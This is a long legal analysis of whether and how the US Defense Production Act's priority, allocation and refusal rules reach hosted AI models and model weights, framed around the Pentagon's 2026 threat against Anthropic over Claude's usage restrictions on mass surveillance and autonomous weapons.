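# How the Defense Production Act and similar emergency supply laws apply to software

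## The Defense Production Act and the 2026 dispute over an AI model

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States law that lets the President direct and finance private production for national defense. Under it, the government can put its orders ahead of a company's other business, require a company to accept a contract, control the distribution of scarce supplies, and pay for new capacity. Several other US statutes and some foreign laws give governments similar powers. The drafters had steel, munitions and medical goods in mind. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, because Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for two purposes. The threat gave practical importance to the obscure question of how far such powers reach when the product is software that the supplier runs for its customers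 and the government wants the supplier to remove something from it.

### Where the act came from and what is left of it

Congress modelled the DPA on the First and Second War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The second act gave the President what became the DPA's main power, to rank military contracts above private deliveries and make companies accept and perform them. Much of that authority lapsed after 1945. When the Korean War broke out in June 1950, the Truman administration wanted it back, and the DPA became law on 8 September. Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a guide for members of Congress, explain that the original act was much broader than the present one. Its seven titles also let the President requisition property, ration consumer goods, cap wages and prices, force the settlement of some labor disputes and restrict consumer credit. These economic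 powers are why the banking committees of the two chambers, rather than the armed services committees, still oversee the act. Four of the titles lapsed in 1953, including Title II, the power to requisition.

Three titles of the Act remain. Title I contains the compulsory powers, most of them in section 101(a). The President may require that contracts he thinks necessary for national defense "take priority over performance under any other contract or order", and to secure that priority he may require any capable person to accept and perform them. He may also control how industry distributes its materials, services and facilities, as far as he thinks necessary and "upon such conditions" as he chooses.

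The government uses the priority power routinely. A contract that carries a government priority rating is called a rated order, and the Defense Department puts a rating in virtually every eligible contract it signs, including those for bombers and the presidential aircraft. Civilian agencies use the power too. Neenan and Nicastro cite a government audit that counted at least 73 uses of Title I for the pandemic between March 2020 and September 2021. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) includes software and IT services among the things the government regularly buys through rated orders.

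The government has used the other two Title I powers much less. These are compelled acceptance (making a capable firm take a contract it would otherwise refuse) and allocation (directing how supplies are distributed or used, and on what conditions). During the Korean War the government used allocation to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. Neenan and Nicastro say that no President has taken an allocation action since the end of the Cold War, though the official report they rely on dates from 2019. Rozenshtein says that both the Trump and Biden administrations used these broader powers in the pandemic to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits to domestic production. He still calls them "largely untested", which seems right. There are few precedents for interpreting the phrase "upon such conditions".

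Title III lets the President offer loans, loan guarantees, grants and purchase commitments to expand production. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that some Canadian, British and Australian businesses can receive them as well as American ones. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), for example, announced up to $150 million for petroleum refineries. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 alone.

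Title VII contains the definitions and general rules, along with some separate powers to obtain information from businesses, form voluntary agreements with industry, and block certain foreign takeovers. The DPA's first prominent use on AI was President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which relied on the information power to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety test results, and model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up a model). The order did not require companies to sell or change anything, and President Trump later rescinded it.

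### Who gives the orders, and for what

The statute gives these powers to the President, but cabinet departments exercise them. Executive Order 13603, of March 2012, divides the Title I powers among six secretaries by type of resource. Agriculture handles food, for instance, and Energy handles energy supplies. Commerce handles the rest, a broad category of industrial materials, services and facilities. Its regulation, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), is the one agencies use most. Commerce has authorized the Defense Department to issue rated orders under the DPAS.

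The executive order also requires a senior official to determine in writing, before any rated order is placed, that the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. For military production, that official is the Secretary of Defense. So if a hosted AI model belongs to Commerce's share of the economy, the Pentagon can both certify its own need and place the rated order, but under rules that Commerce writes and can vary.

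The Defense Production Act's powers are limited by its definition of "national defense", which has widened considerably. In 1950 the term meant the operations of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense. It now covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, and military or infrastructure assistance to foreign countries. Congress last widened the definition in 2009. Presidents have used the act to speed up deliveries of baby formula, and a bill before the current Congress would add housing to the definition. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects in *The Defense Production Act* that the act has become a general-purpose tool of economic intervention under an "ever-expanding definition of national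 defense". This objection is strong for baby formula but weak for the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic, because a contract to supply the armed forces falls within even the 1950 definition. The doubts about that threat concern what the government may demand and from whom.

### A law with an end date

Most of the DPA, including Section 101(a), expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so more than fifty times, often for short periods, but has sometimes missed the deadline. The powers lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, after which Congress backdated the renewal to cover the gap, and they lapsed again in October and November 2025. A stopgap law then extended them to 30 January 2026, and the annual defense bill extended them to 30 September. A few provisions are permanent, including the protection from liability for companies that comply with DPA orders, the rules on voluntary agreements,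 and the review of foreign takeovers.

The DPA's current expiry date comes from another stopgap bill, section 2004 of which moved it from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, and the President signed it on 2 September (Smith, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026). On 9 December the House voted 344 to 74 to fund the government through 19 March (Santaliz, *House passes bill to avert government shutdown*, 2026), but funding the government does not in itself extend the DPA. The powers will outlast 11 December only if Congress enacts another clause like section 2004 or the longer rewrite of the act that a House committee approved in April.

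None of this was in doubt during the dispute with Anthropic. In February 2026 the whole act was in force.

### How a company sells a hosted model

A company that sells access to a hosted AI model keeps the model's weights on computers it owns or rents. The customer's software sends requests over a network and receives the model's answers, and the customer usually pays by volume. The weights are a very large file that anyone with suitable hardware could copy and run, but in this arrangement the customer never receives it. Government work can differ because secret material has to stay on secure networks. By early 2026, Anthropic had put its models on the government's classified networks and had built custom models for national security customers. Running a model on a customer's secure network does not in itself give the customer the right to copy the weights or train them further, which depends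 on the contract.

A supplier can prevent harmful use of such a product in three places. Suppose Anthropic wants to stop an agency from using Claude to build files on everyone who attended a series of lawful protests.

Anthropic can write the limit into the contract. The usage policy, the part of the terms that restricts what a customer may do, would forbid the project but would not technically block it. If an analyst sent the request, the model might well answer it, and the agency would be in breach. Anthropic could then complain, sue or cut off access, but it would first have to discover the breach, which is hard on a classified network.

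The company can also put the limit in the software around the model. A separate program can screen requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the customer, and block those that match a forbidden pattern. Account settings can turn off certain functions for certain customers. The company can remove such a filter for one customer and keep it for the rest without changing the model's weights.

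The last place is the model's trained behavior. A company can train a model so that it tends to decline certain kinds of requests, whoever sends them and whatever the contract says. Removing this tendency generally requires further training, which changes the weights and produces a different model from the one the company sells to everyone else. The effects are harder to confine than those of deleting a contract clause, because the same weights produce all of the model's other behavior.

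These layers often overlap in real products, and people on every side of the argument call all of them "safeguards" or "guardrails". But there is reason to treat them differently in law, because deleting a clause takes only a signature, while retraining a model takes engineers, computing time and judgments about what the new model should do.

### The dispute up to 27 February 2026

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, began his public statement of 26 February by affirming his belief in using AI to defend the United States and other democracies (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Amodei added that Anthropic had been the first frontier AI developer on the government's classified networks and at the National Laboratories.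 Defense and intelligence agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation, among other things.

The contract, however, barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of people in the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human decision. Anthropic had held to both restrictions since it entered the defense market, and the Pentagon originally agreed to them, as Rozenshtein points out.

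The department changed its policy in January 2026, when an AI strategy memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Anthropic's restrictions were incompatible with that wording. On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth warned that if Anthropic refused, the government could use the DPA to compel it to provide its technology on those terms. According to Amodei, the department also threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems and to label the company a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from some government contracts on security grounds. By then, other leading AI developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work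 as well.

Amodei refused on the Thursday, writing, "We cannot in good conscience accede to their request" (TechCentral.ie, *Anthropic says it won’t give US military unconditional AI use*, 2026).

The Pentagon's case depends on the word "lawful". Statutes, treaties and the department's own directives already restrict what the armed forces may do, and under an "any lawful use" clause the supplier adds no restrictions of its own. According to Amodei, the department said it would contract only with companies that accepted this. The position has some merit, because a private firm is an odd body to decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Rozenshtein, who is critical of the DPA threat, thinks Congress should set the rules for military AI, rather than Anthropic or the Pentagon, but Congress had set no substantive rules.

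Anthropic gave a separate reason for each restriction. On surveillance, The Deep View's *Anthropic defies Pentagon over AI guardrails* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI poses "serious, novel risks to our fundamental liberties". A contractual restriction matters only where the law would otherwise permit the use, so this objection implies that existing law permits too much. The objection to autonomous weapons is more technical. Amodei allowed that AI might one day be useful in such weapons but said that the guardrails needed to deploy it that way did not exist yet, so better engineering could remove this objection. The news site PPC Land also stressed that Anthropic described its objection as narrow, with only two uses in dispute.

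Amodei also called the threats themselves "inherently contradictory: one labels us a security risk; the other labels Claude as essential". Rozenshtein also finds them difficult to reconcile. The two labels are logically compatible, since a government might badly need a product and still distrust the company that controls it. But an official who signed both findings in the same week would need to explain how they fit together.

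The Friday deadline, 27 February, passed with no report of a DPA order. The Pentagon instead went ahead with the supply-chain-risk designation. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said his company would challenge the designation in court.

### What exactly was the demand?

Because no order was reported, there is no public text to show what the government would have compelled. The descriptions from the time do not settle it. Amodei wrote of a threat to "force the safeguards' removal", which could refer to any of the three layers. PPC Land placed the two safeguards in the company's contracts. Rozenshtein thought it most likely that the government wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions and with the model itself left alone, but he took the possibility of forced retraining seriously enough to analyze it. The DPA may give a different answer for each version,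 so it helps to separate the things that the government could ask of a company in Anthropic's position:

- **Earlier access.** The government gets the same service as other customers, on the same terms, and its requests go to the front of the queue when computing capacity is short. Rozenshtein regards this authority as well established, and nobody was contesting it in February.
- **Access without use limits.** The weights stay the same, but the contract no longer forbids particular uses. A broader version would also have the company switch off the filters around the model for this one customer.
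- **A changed model.** The company retrains the model so that it stops declining certain requests, and supplies the result.
- **A copy of the weights.** The company hands over the file, and the government runs the model itself. It could then retrain the model too, without the company's help and without the company's knowing.

Most accounts of the dispute leave out the last demand, for the model's weights, though meeting it would make the other three unnecessary. The 1950 act had an obvious tool for this demand, Title II's power to requisition property. Congress let that title lapse in 1953, so a government that wanted the weights would have to find the authority in Title I, which covers contracts, materials, services and facilities.

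## Is software a material, a service or a facility?

Neither section 101(a) nor the DPA's list of definitions mentions software. But the definitions are so broad that deciding which one fits a piece of software is usually harder than deciding whether any does. Hosted access to a model is almost certainly a service, while a file of model weights is the hardest to classify. Rozenshtein points out that the act's coverage of AI does not make every demand on an AI company lawful.

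The priority power in section 101(a) applies to "contracts or orders" other than contracts of employment, and does not otherwise restrict what a contract may be for. The phrase "materials, services, and facilities" appears only in the allocation power. So under the statute alone, a rated order for software has to promote the national defense, but the software does not have to be a material, a service or a facility. Commerce's DPAS rules add that requirement by limiting rated orders to "industrial resources", which they define as materials, services and facilities.

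### The definitions in the statute

Section 702 of the act contains the definitions, which appear in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* as section 4552 of title 50.

The act's definition of "materials" has two parts. The first covers raw materials, commodities, articles, components, products and items of supply. The second adds technical information and services "ancillary to the use of" those things, such as a generator's manual or its installation by a technician. A program that a company sells to customers is a product in ordinary speech. A program that steers a missile is also a component of the missile, and the act's separate definition of "critical component" includes systems and subsystems essential to operating a weapon.

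"Services" is the loosest of the three terms. It covers any effort "needed for or incidental to" purposes that include developing, producing, delivering or using an industrial resource or a critical technology item, and constructing facilities. Congress added "other national defense programs and activities" to the list in 2009. Since then, work that helps a defense program has counted as a service whether or not it results in a physical product.

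"Facilities" covers buildings, structures and other improvements to land, and services relating to their use. Farms, houses of worship and private homes are exempt. A data center qualifies as a building, but a program does not.

The act defines several other terms that sound closer to software, but neither priority nor allocation depends on them. They matter to Title I mainly because the definition of services refers to them. "Industrial resources" means the materials, services, processes and manufacturing equipment needed for an efficient and modern defense industry. "Critical technology" includes any technology the President has designated as essential to the national defense, and a "critical technology item" means materials that directly employ, derive from or use such a technology.

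If the president designated AI as a critical technology, that could not turn something into a material, because a critical technology item must already be one. The designation would widen the range of work that counts as a service, since the purposes that qualify work as a service include developing or delivering a critical technology item. But since 2009 those purposes have also included defense programs in general, so the government would seldom need the wider range.

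The act's most modern wording is in its definition of "critical infrastructure", which covers systems and assets, "whether physical or cyber-based", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health. The term is part of the definition of national defense, so it describes the purposes an order may serve but doesn't settle what the government may order. Suppose attackers disable a power grid's control system and the government wants a security company's software to repair it. The repair is a national defense purpose under the act, but the software still has to qualify as a material or a service. The wording still shows that when Congress added the term in 2003, it expected the act to deal with things that have no physical form.

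### The definition that Commerce removed

The DPAS used to have its own catch-all term, "item". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016) defined it as any material, article, component or "product of any kind, technical information, process, or service". Software would easily have fitted this definition, which listed technical information separately and did not require it to be ancillary to anything.

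That definition is no longer in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) deleted it, effective 21 August 2024. The bureau, which runs the DPAS for Commerce, replaced it with the statute's definitions of materials, services and facilities, leaving out only the part of "services" that concerns transport. The regulation still uses "item" as another name for industrial resources. It defines "industrial resources" differently from the statute, as all materials, services and facilities that the President has not assigned to another department.

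The new wording slightly helps software companies. Before August 2024, Commerce could have relied solely on calling a file of model weights "technical information". Now the file has to be a product or something similar, or be ancillary to one. But the bureau described the rule as a clarification, said it did not change how agencies place rated orders or how firms perform them, and received no public comments on it. A company would therefore struggle to persuade a court that Commerce had meant to give up authority over software without saying so.

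### The argument that the act covers software

The argument has four steps.

1. General-purpose software is not food, energy, a health resource, civil transportation or water, which belong to other departments. It therefore falls to Commerce if it is a material, service or facility at all.
2. A supplier can provide software in two ways. It can hand over a copy, which is a product, or it can run the software for the customer, which takes effort and is therefore a service.
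3. The lists need not be complete. The act defines materials, services and facilities by what each "includes", whereas it defines critical infrastructure and industrial resources by what each "means". Lawyers ordinarily read "includes" as introducing examples, so something closely related to the listed things can qualify too.
4. No exclusion applies. The priority power leaves out contracts of employment, and the DPAS leaves out communications services that are subject to a 2012 executive order. A company that runs a model sends its answers over a network, but it sells the answers, and somebody else usually carries the traffic.

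Baker (2021) reached the same conclusion in *A DPA for the 21st Century*. Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, wrote that the act was drafted "with steel and tanks in mind" but that it is broad enough to cover AI. His examples are mostly inputs to AI, such as chips, cloud computing and labeled data. They support the government's authority to give itself priority for computing power more strongly than its authority to order a finished model.

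A company might attack the second step by arguing that a hosted model answers requests automatically, so no one makes any "effort". I doubt any court would accept this, because the definition includes effort that is merely incidental to a defense program, and staff have to keep the computers running, fix faults and manage the customer's account.

### Three objections

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Mehra (2025) argues that the text and past use of the Defense Production Act both concern tangible goods and supply crises. Truman and Eisenhower used the act for strategic goods during the Korean War, Ford for the Trans-Alaska pipeline, and Trump for ventilators. A lawyer could also cite the rule of interpretation that a word takes its meaning from the words around it. "Products" appears beside "raw materials", "commodities" and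 "articles", so it may mean physical products.

This is a respectable argument about "materials", but it does not work for "services", because a service is intangible whether a mechanic or a software company performs it. The history also supports the objection less than it seems to. The legislators of 1950 were thinking about steel, but they did not write the definition of services, which is the one that best fits hosted software. Congress added that definition in 1992, when it replaced a section that defined materials and facilities but not services, and widened it in 2009.

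Mehra criticizes the 2023 reporting order for AI developers, but she thinks the President can and should use the act in the context of AI. She counts the protection of cyber infrastructure among the act's purposes. As for supply crises, Title I does not currently require a declared emergency. The Congressional Research Service reports that the House committee's bill would add this requirement, limiting Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

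A supplier could make a narrower objection based on the word "ancillary". Software consists of instructions and numbers, so the supplier could call it information, and the act mentions technical information only as ancillary to something else. This objection is somewhat convincing if the government demands design documents or source code (the human-readable text of a program) without buying the product they describe, but less so for a finished program. Unlike a manual for operating a machine, a program does the job itself, so there may be no other product for it to be ancillary to.

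Rozenshtein mentions critical technology items when he considers whether the government could describe retraining as a service, but he cites no presidential designation of AI. A government that relied on the term would need one. Before 2009, the definition automatically included technologies listed in certain official plans, but Congress removed that provision. The only test in the current definition is whether the President considers a technology essential to the national defense, so the President could designate AI fairly quickly. The lack of a designation affects only arguments that use the term, and hosted software can qualify as a service to a defense program without it.

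### Ratings on software contracts

In practice, Rozenshtein says, the government regularly places priority-rated orders for software, though he does not name a particular order. His statement is plausible because Baker puts the Defense Department's uses of Title I at more than 300,000 a year, and the department buys a great deal of software. Neither gives a figure for software alone.

Such a figure is hard to extract because the symbol on each rated order identifies the program it supports, not the type of product. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists many of these symbols, including A1 for aircraft, A3 for ships, A7 for electronic and communications equipment, and C9 for miscellaneous defense needs. A contract for ship-design software could have the same symbol as a contract for propellers.

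Ratings also reach software through subcontracts. A company with a rated order must place rated orders with its suppliers for whatever it needs to fill that order. The bureau's example is a navigation system manufacturer that needs semiconductors, and the same rule would apply if the manufacturer needed a mapping program. A company need not rate a purchase below $125,000, a threshold that many software licenses fall under, if it can get delivery on time without a rating.

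This practice is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of it involves companies that wanted the sale and had no reason to spend money arguing that their products were outside the act. Routine ratings show how the government reads the definitions, which carries some weight, but they do not show how a court would read them if a company objected.

### Six things the government might order

The definitions give firmer answers for some kinds of software supply than for others.

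| What the government orders | Term that fits best | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Data-center capacity | Facilities, and also services | Very sure |
| Hosted access to a model | Services | Very sure |
| Engineers' time, bought from their employer | Services | Very sure |
| A licensed download | Materials, as a product | Fairly sure |
| A model whose weights are already public | Services, for hosting or adapting it | Very sure for the work, less so for the file |
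| A private weights file | Materials, as a product | More likely than not |

Data-center capacity is the easiest to classify because it is closest to what the drafters knew in 1950. The building is a facility, renting space or computing time in it is a service relating to its use, and the machines inside are products. The Code of Federal Regulations also provides for set-asides, which are orders requiring a firm to reserve "facilities capacity" for rated orders it has not yet received. Baker suggests that the government might give itself priority access to cloud computing. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) goes further and argues that the government can use the act to help create a public cloud, paying for the specialized chips under Title III and securing priority under Title I.

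The rules are more complicated when the government wants new capacity. Under the DPAS, a firm may not use a rated order to expand its plant or buy production equipment without specific authority. Production equipment includes capital equipment for furnishing services, which seems to cover servers, and the bureau lists some computers among the items for which a firm may need to request that authority. The data center's electricity is outside the DPAS because it falls under the Department of Energy. These rules affect which approvals are needed and who gives them, but they do not put computing capacity beyond Title I.

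With hosted access, the customer buys the results of the supplier's work. An intelligence analyst uploads a long report and receives a summary, much as if the agency had hired a translation bureau. If the summary supports a defense program, the supplier's work fits the definition of services, and there is no need to rely on the words about technology. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon centered on this arrangement, so arguing that the act does not cover AI at all would have been a poor defense for the company.

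The government can place a rated order with a software company for a month of technical support, because the contract is with the company and the support is a service. It cannot use the priority power to hire the company's engineers, because that would be a contract of employment. A rated order also does not stop an engineer from resigning halfway through the month. This hardly matters for ordinary support, since the company can send someone else, but it could matter a great deal if only a handful of people knew how to do the work. The exception for employment contracts appears in the priority clause but not in the allocation clause. Even so, an official who tried to allocate named individuals as "services" would have to persuade a court that Congress meant the exception to protect employees only from the priority power.

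Suppose next that an agency buys a mapping program, downloads it and runs it on its own computers. The program is a product, just as a boxed copy on a disc was thirty years ago, and it would be strange if the act had covered the disc but not the download. The case is not certain, partly because of the argument about neighboring words and partly because the customer is also paying for legal permission to use the program, which is not obviously a material, a service or a facility. A court could avoid the licensing problem by treating the license as one of the terms of a product sale. Updates and technical support would count as services either way.

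When a model's weights are public, the agency can download them like anyone else, so it has little reason to order them from the developer. It may still lack computers to run the model or people to adapt it for military use, but any capable firm could supply those as services. This matters most when the developer is foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security notes that priority ratings have no legal authority outside the United States, so a rated order could not bind a developer in Paris, though it could bind an American cloud company that already hosts the developer's model. If the developer's license forbids military use, the agency would again face the question about permissions, and an order to the cloud company would not obviously resolve it.

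The best argument that the act covers a private weights file, such as the one behind Claude, is that the file is a product. A company makes it at great expense, and others could use it. The definition does not require a product to be on sale. The weights might also count as a "component", since they are the central part of a working system, though components in the act are mainly parts of equipment.

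The term "technical information" fits Claude's weights badly, even though it seems a natural description of a file full of numbers. Such information must be ancillary to the use of a material, commodity, article, component, product or item, and that list omits services. If the Claude that customers use is a service, the weights are not ancillary to anything in the definition. They are hardly ancillary in the ordinary sense either, because Claude could not run without them. The old definition of "item" would have avoided the problem, and its removal makes the government's argument depend more heavily on "product".

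A careful government lawyer might plead several of these labels at once rather than rely heavily on any one. A court would probably find a model's weights covered if it thought of them as a manufactured good, but if it thought of them as a trade secret, it might look for a power to requisition property, which the Defense Production Act no longer contains.

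## Priority orders and the grounds for refusing them

For most rated orders, an agency adds a few lines to a contract and the supplier delivers on time without rescheduling other orders. The detailed rules matter when a supplier lacks the capacity to fill every order or does not want the rated one. A company that sells hosted AI could face either situation.

### What makes an order rated

CustomsMobile's *Authority*, a reprint of Commerce's rules on rated orders as of May 2025, lists four things that every rated order must contain: a priority rating, a delivery date, the signature of someone authorized to place such orders, and a statement that the order is certified for national defense use and that the supplier must follow the DPAS. A warning in a meeting, like Hegseth's in February, is not a rated order. The Code of Federal Regulations notes a later change to Part 700, in July 2026.

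A rated order must give a delivery date, which is awkward for hosted software. "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count as dates. Customers often buy access to a model by volume under an undated standing contract. If such a contract is rated, each purchase order under it must give a date, and the purchase order counts as rated only from the day the supplier receives it. So an agency probably could not rate its master agreement and then claim priority for every query its analysts sent over the next year. It would have to order a stated amount of capacity for a stated period.

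A rating consists of the letters DO or DX, which give the order's rank, and a program symbol, which does not affect rank. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. A directive from Commerce can outrank a DX order.

DO is the ordinary rating. The Department of Defense (2022) reserves DX for programs that the Secretary of Defense has approved. General Dynamics Mission Systems, a defense contractor, tells its suppliers that the deputy secretary can approve them too. The DX programs in the Navy's purchasing rules, *Priorities and Allocations*, include ballistic missile defense, Trident submarines and presidential helicopters. Commercial software could still receive a DX rating, because a contractor has to use its customer's rating when it orders what it needs for the job. A contractor on the Trident program that needed a hosted model for its work would order the model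 with a DX rating.

An agency can also add a rating to an existing contract. *Changes or cancellations of priority ratings and rated orders*, in the June 2026 text of the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), requires a supplier to apply a new or higher rating from the day it receives the change. The Pentagon could therefore have turned an existing contract with Anthropic into a rated one. That would have given the Pentagon's work higher priority without changing the contract's restrictions.

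### Accepting and scheduling the order

A supplier must accept every rated order unless the rules provide an exception. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, and it must give written reasons if it rejects one. For emergency preparedness orders, the buyer can set a shorter deadline, as little as six hours if a disaster has occurred or twelve if one is imminent.

In four situations the supplier must reject the order, at least for the date requested:

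- It cannot deliver by that date. A clash with unrated or lower-rated orders is not a good enough reason.
- The order is rated DO and would interfere with a DO or DX order that the supplier has already accepted.
- The order is rated DX and would interfere with a DX order that the supplier has already accepted.
- Several orders of equal rank arrive on the same day and the supplier cannot fill them all. It accepts those with the earliest delivery dates, as far as it can, and rejects the rest.

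All four concern timing. In each, the supplier must offer the earliest delivery date it can meet, so the government still gets its order, but later.

Once a supplier accepts a priority order, it must plan its work to meet the delivery date, which includes obtaining whatever it needs from others. It has to delay other customers' orders only if it cannot meet the date otherwise. If two accepted orders of equal rank conflict, the supplier fills the one with the earlier delivery date first, or the one it received first if the dates are the same. A supplier that still cannot resolve the conflict asks the Commerce Department for help.

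### A company with 1,000 servers

Suppose an AI company runs its model on 1,000 identical servers. Earlier DO orders take up 300, unrated commercial orders take up 600, and 100 are idle. An agency now places a DO order for 250 servers from 1 June to 31 August.

The company uses the 100 idle servers and takes the other 150 from its commercial customers, who lose a quarter of their capacity. The scheduling rules let the company decide how to share out the loss. It could slow all commercial customers down equally or postpone large jobs that are not urgent. If it could free 150 servers by moving some work to the night, no commercial customer would need to lose anything. A factory in this position might fill the order from stock and replace it later, but the company cannot store server time.

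Suppose instead that the agency wants 800 servers. The idle servers and the commercial customers' servers total only 700, so the other 100 would have to come from the earlier DO orders, which a new DO order cannot displace. If the new order is rated DO, the company must reject it for 1 June and offer the earliest date on which it could supply all 800. If it is rated DX, the company must accept it and take all the commercial customers' servers and 100 from the earlier DO customers.

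| Servers used by | Before the order | DO order for 250 | DO order for 800 | DX order for 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new order | 0 | 250 | 0 on the date requested | 800 |
| Earlier DO orders | 300 | 300 | 300 | 200 |
| Unrated customers | 600 | 450 | 600 | 0 |
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Oddly, the commercial customers do better when the agency orders 800 servers under a DO rating than when it orders 250. The agency could avoid this result by ordering 700, which would leave those customers with nothing, but it may not use a rated order to obtain more than it needs or to obtain it sooner than needed. A DX rating on the 250-server order would give the company less time to answer and would protect the agency's place against later DX orders, but the same customers would give up capacity.

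The table assumes that the company cannot get more servers. If it rents servers from a cloud provider, it would have to try to rent more before rejecting the DO order for 800. It would send the provider a rated order for the missing 100, with the same DO rating and program symbol as the agency's order. The provider would then have to put that order ahead of its own unrated customers. A retailer or a rival AI company that has never dealt with the Pentagon might lose capacity to a Pentagon program. If the agency's order were rated DX, the company's order to the provider would be too, and the provider's DO customers could also lose capacity.

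The cloud provider has its own 15 working days to answer a DO order, so the AI company's deadline could pass before the company knows whether it will get the servers. The provider also cannot ordinarily use the rating to buy new machines, so in the short run a rating mostly moves existing computing capacity from one customer to another.

### A program that anyone can download

A priority rating is much less useful when the product is a file. If an agency orders 20,000 copies of a mapping program, the vendor can issue 20,000 license keys that afternoon without disrupting other customers' copies or delaying their orders. A rating would help only with scarce resources, such as the engineers who install the program or write an urgent security fix.

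The rating would still matter because the vendor would have to accept the order. A vendor that disliked military work could not turn the agency away if the agency met its ordinary terms and wanted its ordinary product. Likewise, if a company sells access to a hosted model to customers in general, an agency with a rated order can insist on buying access too.

### Why priority leaves safety features in place

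Either priority rating can change when a supplier performs a contract, but not what the contract is for. In the 1,000-server example, the agency's requests would still go through the same filters to the same trained model, under the same usage policy. If an analyst asked for something the model declines to do, it would still refuse under a DX rating, though the response might come sooner.

A supplier may not charge higher prices or impose different terms for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. But the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in 2024 that suppliers do not have to lower their prices or offer better terms for rated orders. A company that puts the same restrictions in all its contracts can therefore include them in a rated one. Its position would be weaker if it had already waived a restriction for a commercial customer with similar needs, because the government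 could then ask for the same waiver.

### Five grounds on which a supplier may refuse

A supplier may also choose to reject a rated order in five cases, as long as it does not discriminate among customers:

1. The buyer will not or cannot accept the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment".
2. The order is for an item the company does not supply or a service it does not perform.
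3. The company makes, acquires or provides the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of production, that it sold in that time, whichever is greater.
4. The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. This ground does not apply when the buyer is the US government.
5. Accepting or performing the order would violate another Commerce rule or order under the DPA or the related statutes.

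The wording is older than the dispute with Anthropic. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) has the same text for the two grounds for refusal that matter most for software, which cover terms of sale and products the company doesn't supply.

A company may refuse a priority order if the agency will not accept its "regularly established" terms of sale. A restriction the company invented after reading the order would not qualify. Anthropic's two restrictions were old enough to meet that requirement, but this ground covers them only if a usage policy counts as a term of sale, which the government could dispute.

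A company can refuse a priority order for a product it does not supply, which protects its choice of what to sell. A company that sells hosted access to its model but has never sold the weights can argue that it does not supply them. It could make a similar argument about a model it would first have to retrain, though the government might answer that the retrained model is the same product with small changes.

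Commerce's rule gives service suppliers more room to refuse orders than some other departments' rules do. Under Commerce's rule, a company can refuse an order for a service it does not perform. The Agriculture Department's rule for food orders and the Transportation Department's rule, both in the eCFR, excuse a supplier only from a service "not capable of being performed", so a company that could do the work but never had would find it hard to refuse. Commerce's more favorable test applies to AI companies because hosted software falls under Commerce.

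The own-use ground could let a company refuse orders for a model it built for its own researchers and never offered to anyone else. The ground for refusing buyers who make the item themselves could apply if a rival AI developer with a defense contract tried to use the contract's rating to get access to Claude. Anthropic could probably refuse because the rival already performs a similar service. It could not refuse on this ground if the Pentagon placed the same order directly.

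The DPAS does not include moral objections among the grounds for refusing a rated order. Amodei wrote that his company could not "in good conscience" agree, but faced with a rated order, Anthropic would have had to recast that objection as one about its terms or its product. Commerce's list also has no general exception for orders that would break the law, whereas Agriculture and Transportation require a supplier to reject an order if federal law prohibits it from meeting the terms. Even so, it is hard to imagine a court enforcing a Commerce-rated order that required a company to commit a crime.

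### When Commerce directs otherwise

All of these grounds, mandatory and optional, apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", and the rule sets no test for when Commerce may direct otherwise. The Pentagon can put a rating on an order by itself, but only Commerce can take away a supplier's right to refuse the order. This is a modest safeguard, since both departments answer to the same President.

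Commerce does issue directives under the DPA. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes one from August 2026 that stops companies from exporting tungsten scrap and shredded lithium-ion batteries without permission. But that was an allocation order, which did not require a company to accept a contract it could otherwise have rejected.

If Commerce removed the terms-of-sale ground for rejecting orders, a company could no longer reject an order because the agency refused its usual contract. It would still be unclear whose terms governed the sale. The company still could not treat rated orders worse than comparable unrated ones, but that rule does not entitle the buyer to write the contract. To get a hosted model without use limits, Commerce would probably have to state the new terms in its direction and defend them as allowed by the act.

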